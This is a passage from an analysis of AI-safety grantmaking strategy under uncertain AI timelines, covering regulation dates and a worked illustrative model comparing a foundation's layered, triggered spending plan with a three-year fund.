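| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | Rules for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 years 1 month |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers | 2 years at most |
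| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | August 2028 | Rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 1 year 5 months |

The European dates have already been pushed back. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Member governments and the European Parliament then backed the dates in the table, which are 16 months later for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for the dangers considered here.

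New York's law applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Publicity will probably influence companies more than the fine does. Illinois's audits could be more demanding, since an outsider will check whether a company follows its own framework. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls this the first such requirement in any American state.

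If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, that system will exist before the first Illinois audit. New York's incident reports will be available in time, but they come only after something has gone wrong. New federal law would come later still. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) notes that most measures in one draft, the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029.

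A legislature can shorten the delay by passing a rule before it is needed and tying it to an event. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would apply only when a company had built a significantly more powerful model. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A federal minimum of this kind would leave states free to act if Congress set its thresholds too high, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

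### Different policies, different evidence

RAND advises governments to match each kind of policy to the evidence that matters for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three policy areas.

| Policy area | When to act | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | Access to unreleased models and people able to assess them |
| Innovation | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Stable funding for research, training and computing facilities |
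| Economic adjustment | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep between jobs |

A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if no one sells it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to test models before release and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that a capability matters more if it changes the balance between attackers and defenders in practice, and a laboratory test may not show whether it does.

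The scheme keeps innovation support steady because research programmes and skilled workers take years to develop, and a government that stops and starts with each forecast wastes much of what it has spent. For a safety planner, this is the least convincing part of the scheme, because public money for more capable AI could bring transformative AI closer. The case for steady funding is much stronger for safety research and training evaluators.

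Governments can usually wait for evidence before changing economic policy, because they can track unemployment and wages and adjust their response. But the systems for delivering help have to be built beforehand. Suppose job losses take six months to show up in the statistics, and a new benefits system then takes two years to legislate and build. People who lose their jobs in January 2028 would get help in July 2030. If the system already exists and needs only a decision to release the money, they could get help in the second half of 2028.

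Even retraining might fail if AI took over much office work at once. Sarma and colleagues warn that it helps only when there are other jobs to train for, and that new jobs might not appear in time. A government that had built a retraining programme would then have prepared for the wrong kind of disruption, while one that had set up a general way of paying people could still use it.

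## A layered plan worked through with numbers

An imaginary foundation has $300 million at the start of 2027. Its figures are illustrative, and all amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Part | Amount | When the foundation spends it | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar tranche | 150 | 50 a year in 2027–2029 | 30 a year of quick work, 20 of slow work |
| Triggered tranche | 90 | All in 2029 if the trigger fires, otherwise 15 a year in 2030–2035 | Quick work |
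| Reserve | 60 | 6 a year in 2036–2045 | Quick work |

Quick work means things like monitors and tests for current models. Slow work means foundational research and training. Three rules determine how much of it is useful when transformative AI arrives:

- Quick work counts in the year the foundation pays for it and the next four years.
- Slow work counts from the fifth year after payment, and lasts.
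- In any year, each dollar above 50 does half as much.

The delay for slow work is about as long as Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, allows for a book. The third rule represents limited capacity. Its returns diminish less sharply than those of the default curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. Raising spending from 50 to 100 buys 1.5 times as much work under this rule, compared with 1.23 times under their curve.

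The trigger is a pair of published indicators with thresholds set in advance. It has to fire early in 2029 because the monitors take nine months to put into use after the alarm and would otherwise not be ready by the end of the year. An officer can release 50, a third of the uncommitted money, on the indicators alone, and the board decides on the other 40.

### How much work is in force at arrival

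By the end of 2029 the foundation has paid for 30 of quick work three times, for a total of 90, and none of the slow work is ready. If the trigger fires, the extra 90 is half as effective because the calendar tranche has already used the year's capacity, so it adds 45.

Without an alarm, the last five payments of 15 each give 75 of quick work by the end of 2035, and the slow work adds 60. By the end of 2045, five payments of 6 each give 30 of quick work, and the slow work still adds 60.

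For comparison, a simpler fund spends 100 a year in 2027–2029, half on quick work and half on slow work, and then closes. Each year's 100 is as effective as 75, so the fund gets the equivalent of 37.5 of each kind of work per year.

| Arrival | Layered plan | Three-year fund |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2029, trigger fired | 135 | 112.5 |
| End of 2029, trigger did not fire | 90 | 112.5 |
| End of 2035, no false alarm | 135 | 112.5 |
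| End of 2035, after a false alarm in 2029 | 60 | 112.5 |
| End of 2045 | 90 | 112.5 |

The three-year fund does better in three of the five rows, and its worst result is far better than the layered plan's. The layered plan came out ahead in the earlier table of regrets, but the scores there were invented and based on the assumption that early projects would be good and triggers useful. When those advantages are written as explicit rules, the layered plan does better only if the trigger is right or arrival falls in the middle period.

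A false alarm leaves the foundation no worse off until the end of 2032. At the end of 2033 it has 115 units of useful work instead of 130, and a year later, when the money released in 2029 no longer counts, it has 60 instead of 135. The board could reduce this loss by spending half the reserve at 6 a year in 2031–2035, which would raise the 2035 figure to 90 but lower the 2045 figure to 75.

### What mixing does and what staggering adds

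The three-year fund hedges without spreading its money over many years. If it bought only quick work, it would have 225 in force at the end of 2029 and nothing in 2035 or 2045. If it bought only slow work, it would have nothing in 2029 and 225 at both later dates. Splitting the money equally between quick and slow work gives it the same amount in force at all three dates.

Suppose a fund instead staggers its spending, at 15.8 a year from 2027 to 2045, but buys only quick work. It has 47 in force at the end of 2029 and 79 at the later dates, less than the three-year fund at each date. Much of the hedging therefore comes from mixing lead times. Under these rules, staggering helps only if capacity is limited, if the foundation learns something that improves its later grants, or if a trigger reliably moves money to the right date.

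If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve like Cook and Corlouer's, the total amount of work matters less than whether it is enough. If safety required 100 units of work, the three-year fund would succeed at all three dates, and the layered plan would succeed at two, provided its trigger worked. If safety required 120 units, the three-year fund would fail at every date, and the layered plan would still succeed at two.

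### How good the trigger has to be

The single indicator described earlier catches 80% of early arrivals and gives a false alarm in 20% of other cases. With it, the layered plan averages 126 for arrival in 2029, 120 for 2035 and 90 for 2045. On average, the plan beats the three-year fund if the chance of arrival in 2045 is below 25% and loses to it if that chance is above 37.5%. Between those two values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split between 2029 and 2035.

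So the layered plan suits people with shorter timelines. In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If those odds applied to transformative AI, the layered plan would average 117.6. Ord's median is 2038, so if 2045 stands for all arrival dates after 2035, he should prefer the three-year fund.

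Acting on an alarm adds 45 if arrival comes in 2029 and loses 75 if it comes in 2035. If those were the only possible dates, the board should act only on alarms that are right more than 62.5% of the time. False alarms lose nothing if arrival comes in 2045, because the quick work they displace would have expired anyway. If a later arrival is equally likely in 2035 and 2045, the required accuracy falls to about 45%.

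Todd found that most recent forecasts were too slow, which is a reason to worry about missing an alarm. But forecasts make a poor trigger for releasing money. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI as 2027 in February 2024, 2028 a year later and the end of 2029 by August 2025. A rule that released money when his median was within three years would have triggered in early 2024, but its condition would no longer have been met eighteen months later.

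### Arrival before 2029

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which made a trigger in 2029 look reasonable. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system was likely in 2027. If transformative AI then arrived by the end of 2027, the layered plan would have only 30 in force, compared with 37.5 for the three-year fund.

The board can fix much of this by letting the trigger fire in any year from 2027. Releasing the 90 in 2027 would raise that year's figure to 75. It would not reduce the 2029 figure, because quick work from 2027 counts through 2031. However, the change would add two years in which a false alarm could occur, and if one did, the gap would come earlier. The board would also have to decide on its first day whether November's evidence already meets the threshold.

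### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | 2029: trigger fires / does not | 2035: no alarm / false alarm | 2045 | Three-year fund, all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 135 / 90 | 135 / 60 | 90 | 112.5 |
| Unspent money grows 5% a year after inflation | 142 / 92 | 162 / 62 | 127 | 116 |
| Half the reserve goes to slow work in 2030–2035 | 135 / 90 | 140 / 65 | 105 | 112.5 |
| Capacity limit of 100 a year | 160 / 90 | 135 / 60 | 90 | 150 |
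| Money above 50 a year does nothing | 90 / 90 | 135 / 60 | 90 | 75 |

Investment growth helps the layered plan most in 2045, when the plan overtakes the three-year fund if returns after inflation exceed about 3.8% a year. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, a survey of 657 American colleges and related foundations, reports average returns of 7.7% a year over ten years and 6.6% over 25. If inflation is 2.5%, the 25-year average leaves about 4%, barely above the 3.8% needed. If researchers' pay rises faster than prices in general, the same return would buy less work.

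The uncommitted 150 could also lose value. If the foundation keeps it in AI shares and they fall by half before 2029, the figures drop to 112.5 in 2029 with the trigger, 97.5 in 2035 and 75 in 2045.

Halving the reserve improves every result after 2029 and makes no earlier result worse. The 30 moved out of the reserve pays for slow work at 5 a year. All of that work still counts in 2045, but half of the reserve's quick work no longer does. Without investment growth, the reserve's later projects would have to do twice as much good per dollar to match the slow work in 2045. That could happen if AI makes research much cheaper, or if the worst problems of the 2040s are ones nobody can work on yet. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects AGI soon only occasionally does better by saving for later.

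Capacity affects the comparison most. If up to 100 a year can be spent usefully, the three-year fund does better in every case except after a correct alarm. If the limit is 50 a year, it does worse in every case except after a false alarm, and the trigger is useless because the calendar tranche has already filled the capacity.

A foundation can raise its own limit by hiring more grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer usually means that money goes unspent for another year. If two extra grantmakers raised the foundation's limit to 100 before the trigger fired, the alarm would add 70 units of work instead of 45.

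A reader objected that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, some have uses for it that fall below Coefficient's bar, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to review them. Finding founders for new projects takes far more staff time than answering applications. The foundation's limit therefore depends partly on its standards and on what it funds, and it will change over time. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, less than a hundredth of what Coefficient alone plans to give in 2026.

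The results also depend on the rules about timing. The three-year fund stays at 112.5 only because its quick work expires just as slow work from the same year becomes useful. If slow work takes seven years, as doctoral training might, the fund has only 37.5 in force at the end of 2033 and 2034. The layered plan has 90 and 95 in those years, so staggering protects against misjudging lead times.

Slow work may not last either. Cook guessed in 2022 that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of the research on that year's language models would still be useful. That implies a loss of 3% to 12% a year. At 3%, the layered plan has 72 in force in 2045 and the three-year fund has 79. At 12%, the layered plan has 44 and the three-year fund has 26.

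### What the board could say afterwards

American charity law judges some of these decisions by what the board knew. NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), a model law for the states, requires the people who manage a charity's investments to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. Vermont's version (Vermont Statutes, 2009) judges compliance by the facts at the time of a decision, "and not by hindsight". The act covers investing and spending from endowments, not the choice of grants, but a board could hold its grantmaking to the same standard.

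The act also lets states presume that a charity is imprudent if it spends more than 7% of an endowment in a year. The foundation spends 17% in 2027, so its donors must have left it free to spend everything. If it is a private foundation, the IRS also requires it to spend at least about 5% of its assets on charitable purposes each year, according to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*. A foundation can carry excess spending forward for up to five years. After a false alarm, the 140 spent in 2029 would cover the required minimum through 2034, but the board would have to pay out about 3 from the reserve in 2035.

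If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029 and the trigger has fired, the board can say that it had 135 units of work in place, a third of them released on evidence it had defined beforehand. It had also spent 60 on slow work because careful forecasters in 2027 still disagreed by decades, and that work came too late. If the trigger did not fire, half the fund is unspent, and the board has the harder task of showing that its indicators were the best available and that it reviewed them on time.

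If arrival comes at the end of 2035, the board can say it kept paying for current monitors after the first three years and that its early research and training grants had matured. After a false alarm, it would have less than half as much to show. It would then have to defend its decisions with the written record of what the indicators showed in 2029, how reliable the board thought they were, and what it did to fill the gap.

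If arrival comes at the end of 2045, the board can say it spent half its money early, when many experts thought time was short, and kept a fifth for problems nobody could describe in 2027. This explanation is convincing if the reserve grew or paid for work that nobody could have chosen at the start. If the board just bought another round of monitors each year, it would struggle to explain why it hadn't funded more slow work in the early 2030s.
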